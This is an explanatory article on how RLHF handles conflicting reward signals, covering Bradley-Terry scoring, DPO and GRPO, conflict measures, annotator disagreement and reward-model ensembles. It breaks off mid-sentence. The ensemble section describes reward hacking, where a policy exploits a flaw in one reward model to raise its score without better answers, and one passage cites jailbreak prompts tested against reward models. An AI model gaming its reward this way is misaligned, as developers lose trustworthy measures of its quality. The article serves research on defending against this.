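# Conflict-aware reward-model alignment: how training handles disagreeing rewards, and where the methods fail

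## What does it mean for two training signals to conflict?

Conflict-aware reward-model alignment is a group of methods for training language models on several signals of quality that do not always agree. A language model first learns to predict text, which makes it fluent and knowledgeable but not particularly useful or safe. Developers then train it further on judgements of its answers, usually by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare answers, a second model learns to reproduce their comparisons by giving each answer a numerical score, and the language model learns to produce answers that score well. The basic procedure uses one score, but developers want an assistant that is both helpful and safe, or both accurate and brief, and they may have several scoring models that differ even on one of these goals. When the scores favour different answers, training needs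 a way to handle the disagreement. Some methods reduce a signal's weight or drop the example; others alter the update, let one signal override the rest, or send the case to a person.

Researchers use "conflict" for at least three situations with different causes, and they measure it in ways that can give different results on the same data. An invented example helps to distinguish these situations. A parent asks a model how to bring down a toddler's fever quickly, and the model produces four responses. Response A gives exact doses of two medicines and no warnings. B gives a dose by body weight and lists the signs that call for a doctor. C recommends fluids, rest and "some medicine". D only advises a visit to the doctor. One reward model scores the responses for helpfulness and another scores them for safety. The last two columns of the table combine these scores in two ways.

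| Response | Helpfulness | Safety | Equal weights | Safety weight 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.30 |

### From comparisons to a trained model

The training data consists of preference pairs, each made up of two responses to one prompt, with the annotator's preferred response marked. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in their survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that data is collected this way because people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

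To turn comparisons into scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the preferred response, $y_l$ for the other one, and $r(x,y)$ for a response's score. The probability that an annotator prefers $y_w$ is then

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

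Training maximises the average of $\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$ over the dataset to find the scoring function $r$ under which the recorded choices are most probable. The result is a reward model, often a pretrained language model whose output layer developers have replaced with one that outputs a single number.

If the helpfulness column came from such a model, an annotator judging helpfulness would choose A over B about 57% of the time (a difference of 0.3) and A over D about 67% of the time. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten to every helpfulness score would not change any predicted choice. The zero point of a reward model is therefore arbitrary. This means the table does not support the claim that A is "more helpful than it is safe", and comparing the raw outputs of two reward models means little until someone has put them on a common scale.

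The language model in training is, from this point of view, a policy $\pi(y \mid x)$: a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Simply maximising its average reward invites trouble. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a policy that can move anywhere may drift to responses that exploit the errors. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it stood before this stage:

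$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over responses drawn from the new policy $\pi$. It is zero when $\pi$ and the old policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are identical, and it grows as $\pi$ gives more probability to responses that $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ rarely gave. The constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence.

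This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

so each response keeps its old probability times a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. Suppose the reference policy gives each of the four fever responses a probability of 25%, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the only reward is helpfulness. The best policy then produces A about 94% of the time, and average safety falls from 0.60 to 0.33.

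A real model has far too many possible responses to compute this solution directly, so algorithms approach it by sampling. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the dominant choice in early large RLHF systems, samples responses, scores them and raises the probability of those that scored better than expected, with a clip on the size of each step. An additional learned function estimates the expected score. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces that function with a simpler baseline, the mean score of a group of responses sampled for the same prompt. A response's advantage, which scales its update, is its score minus that mean, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. On helpfulness alone, the four responses have advantages, before the division, of +0.35, +0.05, −0.05 and −0.35. The update pushes A up and D down by the same amount and barely changes the other two.

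Direct preference optimization (DPO) leaves out the separate reward model. Solving the formula for $\pi^*$ for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x))$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry uses only differences between responses to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and what remains is a loss that developers can minimise on the preference pairs themselves:

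$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

DPO trains the policy to make the preferred response more likely, relative to the other, than it was under the reference policy. It is simpler to run than PPO, but it relies on the same assumption that one number per response can account for people's choices.

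### Several objectives, one number

An objective is one quality that developers want training to improve. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) describes the usual formal setup, which has a vector of true reward functions, a weight for each function, and a separate preference dataset for each objective. An optimiser needs a single quantity to increase, so developers collapse the vector into one number, a step called scalarization. Its simplest form is the weighted sum $s = \sum_i w_i r_i$.

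With equal weights, B scores highest at 0.70. With weights of 0.2 on safety and 0.8 on helpfulness, A scores highest at 0.78. The highest scorer changes from A to B at a safety weight of 0.375. The eight scores don't determine the weight, so someone has to decide how much safety is worth.

A conflict between two rewards does not by itself mean that training must make the model worse than it is now on one of them. The starting policy here is the same as before, with 25% on each response and $\beta = 0.1$. Under equal weights, the best policy gives B about 60% of the time and A about 22%, and both averages improve, with helpfulness rising from 0.55 to 0.63 and safety from 0.60 to 0.66. Under a safety weight of 0.2, with the same disagreement between the scores, helpfulness rises to 0.82 but safety falls to 0.41.

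The way advantages are normalised can also change whether training makes a response more or less likely. Under GRPO with equal weights, A's advantage is about +0.28 after division by the standard deviation. Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, describe a variant called GDPO that normalises the advantages for each reward separately and then adds them. On the fever scores, that sum is about −0.20 for A, so GDPO makes A less likely, while GRPO makes it slightly more likely from the same rewards and equal weights.

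Some comparisons need no weights at all. B scores at least as high as C on both objectives and higher on at least one, so B dominates C. It dominates D as well. Neither A nor B dominates the other. An option that nothing dominates is Pareto optimal, and the set of such options is the Pareto front; here it consists of A and B. Weighted sums do not always reach the whole front. Add a fifth response with 0.72 for helpfulness and 0.5 for safety: nothing dominates it, and yet no choice of weights puts it first, because it lies below the straight line between A and B. (A policy that answered with A 40% of the time and B 60% of the time would match its average helpfulness and beat it on safety, so the loss is smaller than it looks if averages are all that anyone cares about.)

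Training moves a policy by small changes to its parameters, so researchers also need a local version of the idea. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, write one DPO loss per objective, each with its own preference pairs, and call a point Pareto critical if no direction lowers every loss at once. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, the vectors along which each loss rises fastest, is zero. With two objectives, either the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. Every Pareto-optimal solution is Pareto critical, but the reverse does not hold, so training can settle at a critical point that other parameter settings dominate.

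In DPO, a contradictory pair might have response A preferred in the helpfulness data and response B preferred in the safety data. Both losses depend on the same margin, the amount by which training has raised the probability of A relative to B, but one loss falls as the margin increases and the other rises. With equal weights, their sum is smallest when the margin is zero, so training on this pair alone would leave the odds between A and B unchanged from the reference policy.

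### Three conflicts under one name

The fever table shows a conflict between objectives, and both of its columns may be accurate. Response A is more helpful and response B is safer, and better annotators or a larger reward model would not change that.

Ordinary RLHF hides such conflicts more than it resolves them. *Personalized Soups* (2023) interprets training on one general reward as implicitly maximising a sum of qualities that annotators tend to like, such as informativeness and kindness. A single sum cannot accommodate people with opposing preferences, such as one who wants a concise, unpretentious answer and another who wants an informative, polite one.

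Sometimes the opposition is there by construction. In one of Lu and Jiang's experiments, on a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, the "helpfulness" reward rises with the number of words up to 150, while the "conciseness" reward goes to responses shorter than the running average. These are fixed rules and not learned scorers, so no reward model can be in error about them. They simply pull length in opposite directions. (Whether a word count deserves to be called helpfulness is another matter. Lu and Jiang defend it as a proxy, citing earlier evidence that most of the reward gain in helpfulness training comes from longer responses.)

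How strongly two objectives conflict also depends on the task. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) reports how often two objectives' reward models ranked a pair of responses in the same order, using responses from a model trained on neither objective. On dialogue, the reward models disagreed systematically. On a summarization task, agreement was close to 50%, as it would be for two unrelated scores. When the experimenters switched to a different summary reward model, whose agreement with the faithfulness reward was even closer to chance, the choice of weights made almost no difference. One method gave nearly identical responses at every weighting, and the results of another, which trains a separate policy for each weighting, varied only slightly. Although the two rewards ranked about half of the pairs in opposite orders, there was hardly any trade-off between them, presumably because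 responses that did well on both were easy enough to find.

Other work locates the conflict in individual preference pairs in the training data. Xu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Conflicts in Multi-Objective Alignment through Reward Consistency*, use reward models to judge whether a pair serves all objectives together. For image generation, *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) replaces the single preferred-or-not label with a vector of outcomes, so that a pair like A and B counts as a win on one quality and a loss on another. Both approaches rely on reward models to determine which objective favours which response, and the second paper acknowledges that the accuracy of those models limits how good the result can be.

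Reward models for the same objective can also disagree, which is a different problem. Suppose the helpfulness scores in the table are averages over three models. The three give A scores of 1.3, 0.9 and 0.5, and B scores of 0.65, 0.6 and 0.55. (Bradley-Terry scores have no upper limit, so they can exceed 1.) The averages are still 0.9 and 0.6, but the third model ranks B above A. This disagreement doesn't involve safety. If "helpfulness" has one definite meaning, at least one model is wrong, and in principle more evidence would show which.

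Two scorers described as measuring the same thing can measure different things. When they do, an apparent error is really an unstated conflict between objectives. In *Targeting Misalignment*, Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) labelled the same kind of safety data with two judges, a strong reward model and the language model GPT-4o, and got somewhat different results from training on each set of labels. They suggest that GPT-4o may apply a different safety preference.

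Liu, Khajavi and colleagues are mainly concerned with conflict between a reward model and the policy itself. It arises when the base policy, the model before reward-based training, gives a very low probability to a response with a high reward, or a high probability to one with a low reward. Suppose the base policy answers the fever question with A, B, C and D at probabilities of 5%, 15%, 30% and 50%, the exact reverse of their order by helpfulness. The paper measures the conflict for each response with the Proxy-Policy Alignment Conflict Score, which is the absolute difference between the response's reward and its log-probability, after each is standardised over a sample of responses to the prompt. A scores about 2.9 and D about 2.6, against 0.4 for B.

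Some disagreement between the reward and the base policy is the reason for training at all, since a reward that agreed with the policy everywhere could only sharpen what the policy already does. Two of the paper's safety examples show that a response's log-probability and reward are a poor guide to which model is right. A response discouraging violence had a log-probability of −462 and a reward of 3.48, and the reward model was correct to favour it. A response with advice on hiding the disposal of toxic chemicals had a log-probability of −412 and a reward of 3.91, and the reward model was badly wrong. Neither model's training had covered that category of harm.

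Response length may also distort the score. The log-probability of a whole response is a sum over its tokens (the word pieces a model writes one at a time), so long responses tend to get low values whatever their merit. Standardising within a prompt makes the two scales comparable but does not remove the effect of length, so the score may partly reflect a reward model favouring longer answers than the policy usually gives.

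### Measuring a conflict

The simplest measure counts **opposite rankings**. Take every pair of responses to a prompt and ask whether two scorers put them in the same order. Of the six pairs in the fever case, helpfulness and safety reverse four: A with B, A with C, A with D, and C with D. Kendall's tau turns the count into a number between −1 and 1,

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs in the same order} - \text{pairs in opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}},$$

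which here is (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues use this formula to compare a reward model with a policy, under the slightly confusing name "Kendall-Tau Distance", although higher values mean closer agreement. All it needs is two orderings of the same responses. The scores can be on different scales, and one of the orderings can come from probabilities. The price is that every reversal counts the same. C and D are in opposite order because of a safety gap of 0.1, and they count exactly as much as A and B with a gap of 0.5. Neither C nor D is even on the Pareto front, so that reversal has no bearing on which response is best.

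**Spread across reward models** is usually the standard deviation or variance of the scores that several models of the same objective give to a single response. In the example with three helpfulness models, the standard deviation is about 0.33 for A and 0.04 for B, so A's score is more doubtful. Some methods subtract a penalty for such spread from the reward. But each model's zero point is arbitrary, and adding one to every score from a single model changes the spread for every response without changing any ranking. The variance of the *difference* between two responses' scores avoids this problem because any constant offset cancels, and Liu, Shi and Sun list it as a way to choose which comparisons to send to annotators. For A minus B, the three models give 0.65, 0.30 and −0.05, a standard deviation of about 0.29.

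A low spread may only mean that the models share a mistake, for instance because they learned from the same data. Spread also has no necessary connection to conflict between objectives. Even if three helpfulness models agreed exactly with one another, and three safety models did too, the two groups would still rank A and B in opposite orders.

**Covariance between rewards** takes the size of the gaps into account. For one prompt it is

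$$\mathrm{Cov}(r_1, r_2) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[(r_1(y) - \bar r_1)(r_2(y) - \bar r_2)\big],$$

where the bars denote averages over the policy's responses. With equal probabilities the fever scores have a covariance of −0.0325. Dividing by the two standard deviations, 0.25 and about 0.187, gives a correlation of about −0.695. The input is a numerical reward for each of several sampled responses, which a GRPO run produces anyway. Covariance depends on the units of the rewards and correlation does not.

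Both depend on which responses the policy gives. Suppose training has made A so rare that it no longer appears in the sample. The covariance over B, C and D is about +0.0033, even though no score has changed and C and D are still in opposite order. Lu and Jiang make the same point about real training, where the sign can flip as the policy changes. They track the covariance of each reward with the combined score, which predicts whether a small training step raises that reward.

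The **cosine between gradients** asks what two objectives would do to the model's parameters. If $g_1$ and $g_2$ are the gradients of the two losses, the cosine is

$$\cos(g_1, g_2) = \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\|g_1\|\,\|g_2\|},$$

and a negative value means that a small step taken for one objective alone makes the other worse. This is the usual definition of conflict in research on training one network for several tasks, and methods that correct each update start from it. It is also the most expensive of these measures, since it requires access to the parameters and a separate gradient computation for each objective.

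In a toy setting, comparing gradients gives the same result as comparing rewards. If a policy has one adjustable number per response and starts with equal probabilities, the gradient of average helpfulness is proportional to (0.35, 0.05, −0.05, −0.35) and that of average safety to (−0.30, 0.20, 0, 0.10). The cosine between them is −0.695, the same as the correlation of the rewards. The angle is about 134 degrees, short of the 180 that would make the policy Pareto critical, so some small steps improve both objectives. In a real network, a parameter that makes A more likely also affects the other three responses and responses to other prompts, so the cosine no longer has to match the correlation. Two rewards can favour different responses while their gradients mostly change different parts of the network, which gives a cosine near zero.

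Lu and Jiang's experiments suggest that measures of conflict can miss a decline in one of the rewards. They trained small language models on competition mathematics with rewards for accuracy, clarity and conciseness, and tracked the cosines between the objectives' gradients on three models. The cosines stayed mostly non-negative and drifted towards zero, so the objectives did not conflict by the usual definition. Yet with equal weights, the accuracy of Qwen2.5-1.5B-Base fell from a peak of about 0.50 to 0.36 as its answers grew shorter, whereas the same model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.535. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score also showed almost no sign of the problem, since it was negative on practically none of the training prompts. Covariance was more informative on the instruction benchmark, where the word-count reward had a negative covariance with the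 combined score on about 42% of prompts and ended slightly below where it began. Lu and Jiang attribute the misses to their covariance describing only a single small training step. A gradient cosine has the same limitation, and a run of several hundred steps keeps changing the responses on which both are measured.

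## Does a disagreement show an error or a real difference in values?

A count of opposite rankings or a spread of scores shows how much two signals disagree, but not why. If annotators split 60–40 between responses A and B in the fever example, some may have been tired, they may want different things from an assistant, or the instructions may not have made clear whether a bare list of doses counts as helpful. The cause matters because a remedy for one kind of disagreement can do harm when applied to another.

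| Cause | Response that fits | What goes wrong if developers misread it |
|---|---|---|
| Label noise: annotators slip or rush | Average several labels per pair | The model learns random slips as if they were minority opinions |
| Too little data: reward models guess on unfamiliar responses | Collect labels there, and penalise uncertain scores until then | An average of guesses looks like a reliable score |
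| Shared bias: everyone favours long answers, for example | Control for the bias, or use expert labels | Developers take agreement for accuracy, and training amplifies the bias |
| Unequal score scales | Rescale the scores | The signal with the biggest numbers wins by accident |
| Missing context: the right answer depends on facts outside the prompt | Supply the context, or ask the user | Training settles on an answer for the commonest case |
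| Annotators with different values | Condition on the user, or choose a combining rule openly | The majority's taste becomes the standard for everyone |
| A real trade-off between goals | Choose weights or a priority | Developers pay for more labels and the conflict remains |

Averaging works well for noise because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. If each annotator picks the worse response by mistake 20% of the time, a majority of five is right about 94% of the time. But if 20% of annotators actually prefer the other response, extra votes only give a more precise estimate of that 20%, and a majority label leaves out their preference.

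A shared bias is harder to notice because it produces agreement. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists two common examples: longer answers look more helpful, and annotators prefer fluent but wrong answers. More labels from similar annotators would only make the reward model more confident in the mistake. An added scorer without the bias would disagree with the others and look like the outlier, even though it was the better scorer.

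A scale error can look like a value judgement. If the helpfulness scores in the fever table were five times as large, equal weights would put A first instead of B, even though nobody had decided to put helpfulness ahead of safety and no annotator's ranking had changed.

### What one reward model learns from two groups

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. It may be the annotator's income, the instructions for that batch of labels, or a passing lapse of attention. They prove that Bradley-Terry training on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, named after a voting rule that gives an option credit for every rival it beats. For a set $\mathcal{A}$ of responses,

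$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b \in \mathcal{A}} P(a \succ b),$$

where $P(a \succ b)$ is the probability that an annotator drawn from the mixed population prefers $a$ to $b$. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model free to give each response any score.

Ignoring a small regularisation term, the loss is lowest when each response's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, equal its observed wins. The model has only one score per response to match that total, so a response with more wins overall gets a higher score, whoever preferred it.

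Suppose 60% of annotators always choose the response with the higher helpfulness score in the fever table, and 40% always choose the one with the higher safety score. A beats each of its three rivals with 60% of the votes. B gets only 40% of the votes against A, but everyone prefers it to C and D. Averaged over the three rivals, the win rates are 0.60 for A, 0.80 for B, 0.33 for C and 0.27 for D, so the reward model ranks B first. Majority rule would choose A instead, because 60% of annotators prefer it to every other response. The fitted model also predicts that annotators will choose B over A about 68% of the time, when only 40% do.

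Whether the reward model prefers B, which looks like a sensible compromise, depends on which responses the developers happened to include. If annotators compare only A and B, A wins 60–40 and the reward model puts A first, although nobody has changed their mind. Averaging utilities instead gives 0.66 for A and 0.68 for B, if the two columns share a scale. By that rule, B is better whether or not C and D are in the data, so the reward model trained only on A and B makes the wrong choice. Training can also turn a small majority in the labels into a policy that chooses the majority's response almost every time. The 60–40 split gives a reward gap of about 0.41, and with $\beta = 0.1$ a policy that starts from even odds ends up producing A about 98% of the time.

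B has the higher average because the safety-minded group sees a gap of 0.5 between the two responses, while the other group sees a gap of only 0.3. Comparisons record which response an annotator prefers, but not by how much. If the safety-minded group's gap were 0.4, every annotator would make the same choices, but the average would favour A. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that, in their setting, no algorithm can always recover the ranking by average utility from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

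The paper's example is a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on customers' comparisons removes this information, even though it only slightly inconveniences the majority and is very valuable to the rest. Regression on numerical ratings would converge to the average utility and keep the information. The paper acknowledges that averaging is also risky, because it gives great weight to whoever has the most extreme preferences.

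If the hidden context is plain noise, adding independent errors with the same well-behaved distribution to every response, the Borda count and average utility give the same ranking. Standard training therefore copes with noise, the kind of disagreement it was designed for. When annotators' values differ, it applies a voting rule that nobody chose and that annotators can manipulate. In the fever example, if the 60% group falsely ranked B last, A would come first.

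Siththaranjan and colleagues address hidden context by having the reward model output a distribution of utilities for each response. They tested this on HH-RLHF, a dataset in which annotators judged half of the comparisons by helpfulness and half by harmlessness. The statistic $r^2$ measures the share of variation in utility that the response itself explains, and a low value suggests hidden context. With normal distributions, $r^2$ was 0.89 on the helpfulness data, 0.77 on the harmlessness data and 0.53 on the two combined, so it detected the mixture without labels for the objective. A version with discrete utility levels gave 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Because 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and from harmlessness data alone in the other, $r^2$ is useful for comparing datasets but does not provide a fixed threshold.

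### Why annotators disagree

Researchers could not easily check how common such differences are in real data while public datasets had one annotator per pair or only merged labels. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) released the individual annotations behind two datasets. MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs with four annotators each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five annotators who score each response for helpfulness from 1 to 5. They called a pair diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better, not counting pairs where no one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged.

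The researchers developed a list of causes from 100 diverging pairs per dataset, and three of them then labelled another 50 from each to check it. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, at 38% in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Format accounted for 20% and 32%, prompts with more than one reasonable reading for 20% and 22%, and errors in the responses, which some annotators miss or weigh differently, for only 14% and 24%. On this evidence, treating every minority label as a mistake is wrong most of the time. The percentages rest on small samples, though, and on the researchers' own reading of each pair. Their agreement was moderate (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was just under 0.6 on both datasets).

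Zhang and colleagues then trained reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured the win probability each model assigned to the response it scored higher. For a Bradley-Terry model trained on MultiPref's majority labels, this probability averaged 0.786 on high-agreement pairs, 0.798 on diverging pairs, and 0.820 on pairs where annotators had significant preferences in both directions. Training on every individual label lowered the averages overall, but those for high-agreement and diverging pairs were still nearly equal, at 0.669 and 0.663. On HelpSteer2, the models were only slightly less confident about diverging pairs.

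Their alternative predicts a mean and a variance for each response and trains on the whole spread of labels, including ties and the difference between slight and significant preferences. The test measured how often a randomly chosen diverging pair received a higher disagreement score than a high-agreement pair, where chance is 0.5. Single-score reward models got between 0.40 and 0.49. The new model reached 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.582 on HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy in predicting preferences. A version that predicts the full distribution of 1-to-5 scores reached 0.648 on HelpSteer2. Despite these improvements, a filter built on the disagreement scores would still miss many contested pairs and flag many uncontested ones.

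Evaluation can also overlook disagreement between annotators. A language model acting as judge picked a winner in 73.8% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged, and in 73.1% of the pairs with high agreement. When annotators were divided over whether to answer or refuse, the judge usually favoured the answer. A model deliberately trained to refuse in such cases would therefore usually lose, even though annotators disagreed about whether it should refuse.

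### How far labels can separate noise from values

Suppose that in one population everybody prefers response A to response B but picks the wrong one 20% of the time, while in another nobody makes mistakes and 20% of people prefer B. With one label per person on this pair, both populations give an 80–20 split, and no statistical method can tell them apart from those labels. Collecting more labels of the same kind would not help, but asking the same people again would, because the error-prone annotators repeat their first answer 68% of the time and the others always do.

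In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) draw on decades of survey research to argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion, or form one on the spot from whatever the wording brings to mind. They propose repeating items across sessions to detect missing opinions and rewording equivalent items to detect improvised ones. They recommend that developers exclude or down-weight answers with no opinion behind them. Improvised preferences still carry some information, but they call for better questions and cautious use. For stable preferences, they recommend training with methods that allow for differences in values.

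Removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. Some flips are unsurprising, since dropping any annotators can tip a close vote. The shift in the mean is more informative, because purely random answers would not push ratings consistently in one direction. Inconsistent annotators may also differ from the rest in outlook, in which case a filter meant to remove noise would also remove a point of view.

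Consistent answers don't always show that annotators disagree about values. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative", and another as "emotionally supportive". Both would give the same answers on a retest, but their disagreement would be about the meaning of a word. Ghafouri and colleagues would rewrite the question in that case, whereas a real difference in values might justify personalised models. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need either several items per concept and information about the annotators, or to ask the annotators how they understood the task.

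Other recent work assumes where the line between error and real difference falls. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) treats conflicting labels as noise and estimates that noise rates in public datasets range from minor to nearly 50%. It also reports more disagreement on complex or ambiguous prompts. Neither finding favours the noise interpretation, because evenly divided opinion would also give a rate of 50%, and legitimate differences are to be expected on ambiguous prompts. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does separate errors from subjective disagreement, filtering out logical inconsistencies and modelling the remaining disagreement as a distribution. But it limits subjective disagreement to variation that leaves the basic preference intact, which excludes two people who rank A and B in opposite orders.

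Such definitions affect whose judgements the model learns from. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier evidence that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups, and it treats the choice of how to merge labels as partly normative. Repeating questions can identify much of the random noise, but no dataset can settle how much weight a stable minority deserves.

### Choosing a response when the cause is unknown

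Developers can also treat disagreement as a risk and avoid responses that some people would rate very badly, whatever the cause of the disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined HH-RLHF data preferred the harmful response for 25.1% of jailbreak prompts. Two versions that predicted a distribution of scores for each response did worse when responses were ranked by their mean scores, at 30.5% and 32.1%. Ranking responses by a pessimistic estimate, the bottom 1% point of each distribution, cut the rates to 20.3% and 13.4% respectively, but accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons fell from 68.2% to about 66%.

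Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply a similar idea when a model is already in use. Their method, Disagreement-Aware Alignment via Risk-Constrained Decoding, leaves the trained model unchanged. The model generates several candidate responses, and DARC selects one using a set of ratings $R_1, \dots, R_n$ for each candidate. In place of the mean rating it uses the entropic value

$$V_\alpha = -\frac{1}{\alpha}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\alpha R_i}\right),$$

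in which low ratings count for more than high ones. As $\alpha$ approaches zero, $V_\alpha$ approaches the mean, and for very large $\alpha$ it approaches the lowest rating. The mean minus $V_\alpha$ is called the risk premium. Suppose four people rate one response 10, 10, 10 and 4, and another 8 across the board. The means are 8.5 and 8. With $\alpha = 1$ the divisive response has an entropic value of about 5.4 and loses. With $\alpha = 0.1$ it has about 8.1 and wins, so the choice of $\alpha$ is itself a judgement about how much one unhappy reader matters.

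The basic rule picks the candidate with the highest $V_\alpha$. A variant called DARC-τ also caps the risk premium. Another, DARC-ε, picks the candidate with the smallest spread among those whose value is within ε of the best. In a test on MT-Bench, a set of chat prompts, one group of human raters supplied the scores for selection and a separate group judged the results. Picking the highest mean gave an average rating of 7.56, and DARC-ε gave 8.08. The average over the worst 10% of prompts rose from 6.73 to 7.62. The gain was 1.04 points in the fifth of prompts with the most disagreement and 0.125 in the fifth with the least, where most comparisons were ties.

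One detail bears on the question of causes. A cautious rule should normally give up some average quality in return for fewer bad outcomes, yet here the average went up. The likeliest explanation is that part of the spread was estimation error. A candidate with scattered ratings can reach the top by luck, and penalising the scatter corrects for that. If so, the gain does not show that DARC handles differences in values well. (The paper also reports a combined score, the mean minus a multiple of the spread. On the disputed prompts, its values for two of the DARC variants are 0.3 higher than the listed means and spreads imply, so the separate figures are safer to rely on.)

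Because several human ratings per candidate are rarely available in practice, DARC can instead reword each response a few times without changing its style, score the versions with a reward model, and use the spread of those scores. The spread measures how sensitive the reward model is to phrasing rather than how much people disagree, but the two were related. Their rank correlation was 0.65, or 0.41 after controlling for mean reward and length, and 64 of the 100 prompts with the most human disagreement were also among the top 100 by this measure. Zou and colleagues describe it as a screening signal, not a calibrated estimate, and list the limited pool of candidates and bias in the scorers among the method's limitations.

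DARC also gives everyone the same response. That would probably work well for the Pell Grant question, since a sentence about financial aid barely inconveniences wealthy students. But when any frank answer will displease some readers, DARC's caution favours an answer that nobody minds much, even if a more direct one would have been better for most readers.

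## What can be done when reward models for the same goal disagree?

DARC chooses among finished responses, but the same problem arises during training. Several reward models for one goal, called a reward-model ensemble, give different scores to each response the policy samples, and training must combine these scores into a single number for each update. Developers usually build an ensemble by training the same model several times with different random seeds, hoping that the copies will make different mistakes. If the policy then finds a response that one model scores too highly, the others can limit how much reward it gains. Ensembles are therefore mainly a defence against reward hacking, where the policy's score rises but the quality of its responses does not.

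Suppose three helpfulness models score three new responses. A is sound and ordinary. B is a poor response that exploits a flaw in the first model. C is a poor response that none of the models can recognize as poor, such as a tidy list of invented facts.

| Response | Three scores | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.1 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9 | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.00 |
| B | 5.0, 1.0, 0.6 | 2.20 | 0.60 | 1.81 |
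| C | 4.0, 4.1, 3.9 | 4.00 | 3.90 | 4.00 |

### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

The last three columns follow rules that Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared for training language models. Averaging puts B ahead of A, because the mistaken 5.0 outweighs two low scores. Worst-case optimization uses the lowest score, which puts A ahead. It protects the policy as long as at least one model does not overrate the response. Uncertainty-weighted optimization subtracts a penalty for spread from the mean:

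$$R(x,y) = \mu - \lambda\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(R_i(x,y) - \mu\big)^2,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean of the $k$ scores. B's variance is about 3.95 and A's is 0.007, so with $\lambda = 0.1$ the penalty takes 0.39 off B and almost nothing off A. The order depends on the setting: with $\lambda$ below about 0.05, B comes out ahead again.

C beats A by about two points under all three rules. Its scores hardly vary, so a larger $\lambda$ makes no difference.

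The two cautious rules also need scores with a common zero point. Subtracting two points from every score the first model gives doesn't change its rankings, but A's scores become 0.0, 2.1 and 1.9, B's become 3.0, 1.0 and 0.6, and both cautious rules now favour B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a small term to the reward-model loss that pulls the two scores in each preference pair towards a sum of zero.

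### One formula behind the three rules

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from one expression. They treat a response's reward as uncertain, with a probability distribution $p$. In an ensemble of $K$ models, each score has probability $1/K$. An imaginary adversary may replace $p$ with a gloomier distribution $Q$, but pays for moving away from $p$:

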